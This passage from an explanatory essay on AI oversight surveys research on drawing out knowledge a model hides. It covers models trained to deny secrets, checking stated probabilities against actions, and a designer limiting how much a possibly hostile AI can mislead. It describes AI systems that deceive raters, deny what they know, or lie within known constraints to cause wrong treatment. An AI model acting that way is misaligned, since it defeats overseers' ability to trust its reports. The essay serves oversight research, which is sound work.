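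The other result assumes the raters are right about every training question but would be wrong about some others. If training selects systems only by their score, it may still produce a simulator. Feedback on a system's behaviour therefore can't guarantee honesty, even when all the feedback is correct.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that simulators are likely. Predicting people's mistakes takes extra work, so training might favour the simpler direct translator. Developers could also examine the model's internal workings instead of relying only on its answers. But the proof leaves out one difficulty by assuming that the developers and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. In practice, an owner may have no concept of commands hidden in files, and so be unable to ask about them.

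Even the training questions take a lot of work to prepare, because the most useful ones are about flaws that are hard to find, and somebody has to establish the right answers first.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can recover knowledge that a model denies having. They trained models to act on a secret, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it when asked. The most effective technique was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. Because the researchers had planted the secrets, they could tell when an auditor had succeeded, but with a real generator nobody may know whether any hidden knowledge remains.

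Another approach, proposed in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), is to ask a model for a probability and, separately, for an action. If its actions predict the truth better than its stated probabilities alone, the model has information that those probabilities leave out. For example, a model might give two programs the same 5% chance of having a hole but keep choosing the safe one when asked which to install.

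*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for optimism that capable models' statements usually match their behaviour. The paper infers a model's belief from many different responses, then measures how well that belief predicts the model's other outputs. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted those outputs more than 90% as well as the inferred belief did. Weak models' stated probabilities did much worse. However, a model that consistently simulated a human could pass the same test.

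*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight behind each judgement was. After training, the developer asks the model to respond as if an ideal evaluator were judging the answer. This could draw out knowledge that ordinary raters would never reward. But no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the developer still has to trust the model to extrapolate correctly from the evaluators who did.

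### Limiting what the generator can affect

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who can't tell whether an AI system is working for or against them. The designer decides which patients should get a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it counts as 1, treating one who doesn't counts as −1, and leaving a patient untreated counts as 0.

Suppose reliable records show that 25% of patients need the treatment. With no other information, the designer treats nobody, because treating everybody would give 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per patient. The designer could let the AI system use one more attribute, which separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. The AI system reports what share of each group needs treatment, and the designer treats any group where that share is at least half.

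The AI system can lie about the share of each group that needs treatment, but its claims have to match the known overall share of 25%. To get the larger group treated, it would have to claim that at least 49.5% of all patients need treatment, which the records rule out. It can get only the smaller group treated, so it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients.

An honest AI system also can't help more than 1% of patients. An attribute that separated off 25% of patients might pick out exactly those who need treatment, for a gain of 0.25 per patient, or lead the designer to treat 25% who don't, for a loss of 0.25. Possible gains and losses grow at the same rate here, so a designer who simply weighs them by how likely each seems should allow either the full 25% or nothing. The 1% attribute suits someone who can't accept more than a certain loss.

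The limit is much weaker when the records are less decisive. If 50% of patients need treatment, the AI system can get either the 1% or the 99% treated, because 49.5% is now a believable figure. In another of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute identifies exactly those patients. A hostile AI system can report that nobody in that group needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. This matches the records, so the designer treats only the 60% who don't need it.

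The shop owner could apply the same idea to prices by letting an AI system set them for 1% of the products. The idea works less well for code. The owner has no records that would reveal a false claim about security, and letting the AI system write only 1% of the program wouldn't limit the damage to 1%, because one flaw in that code can expose every customer's address.
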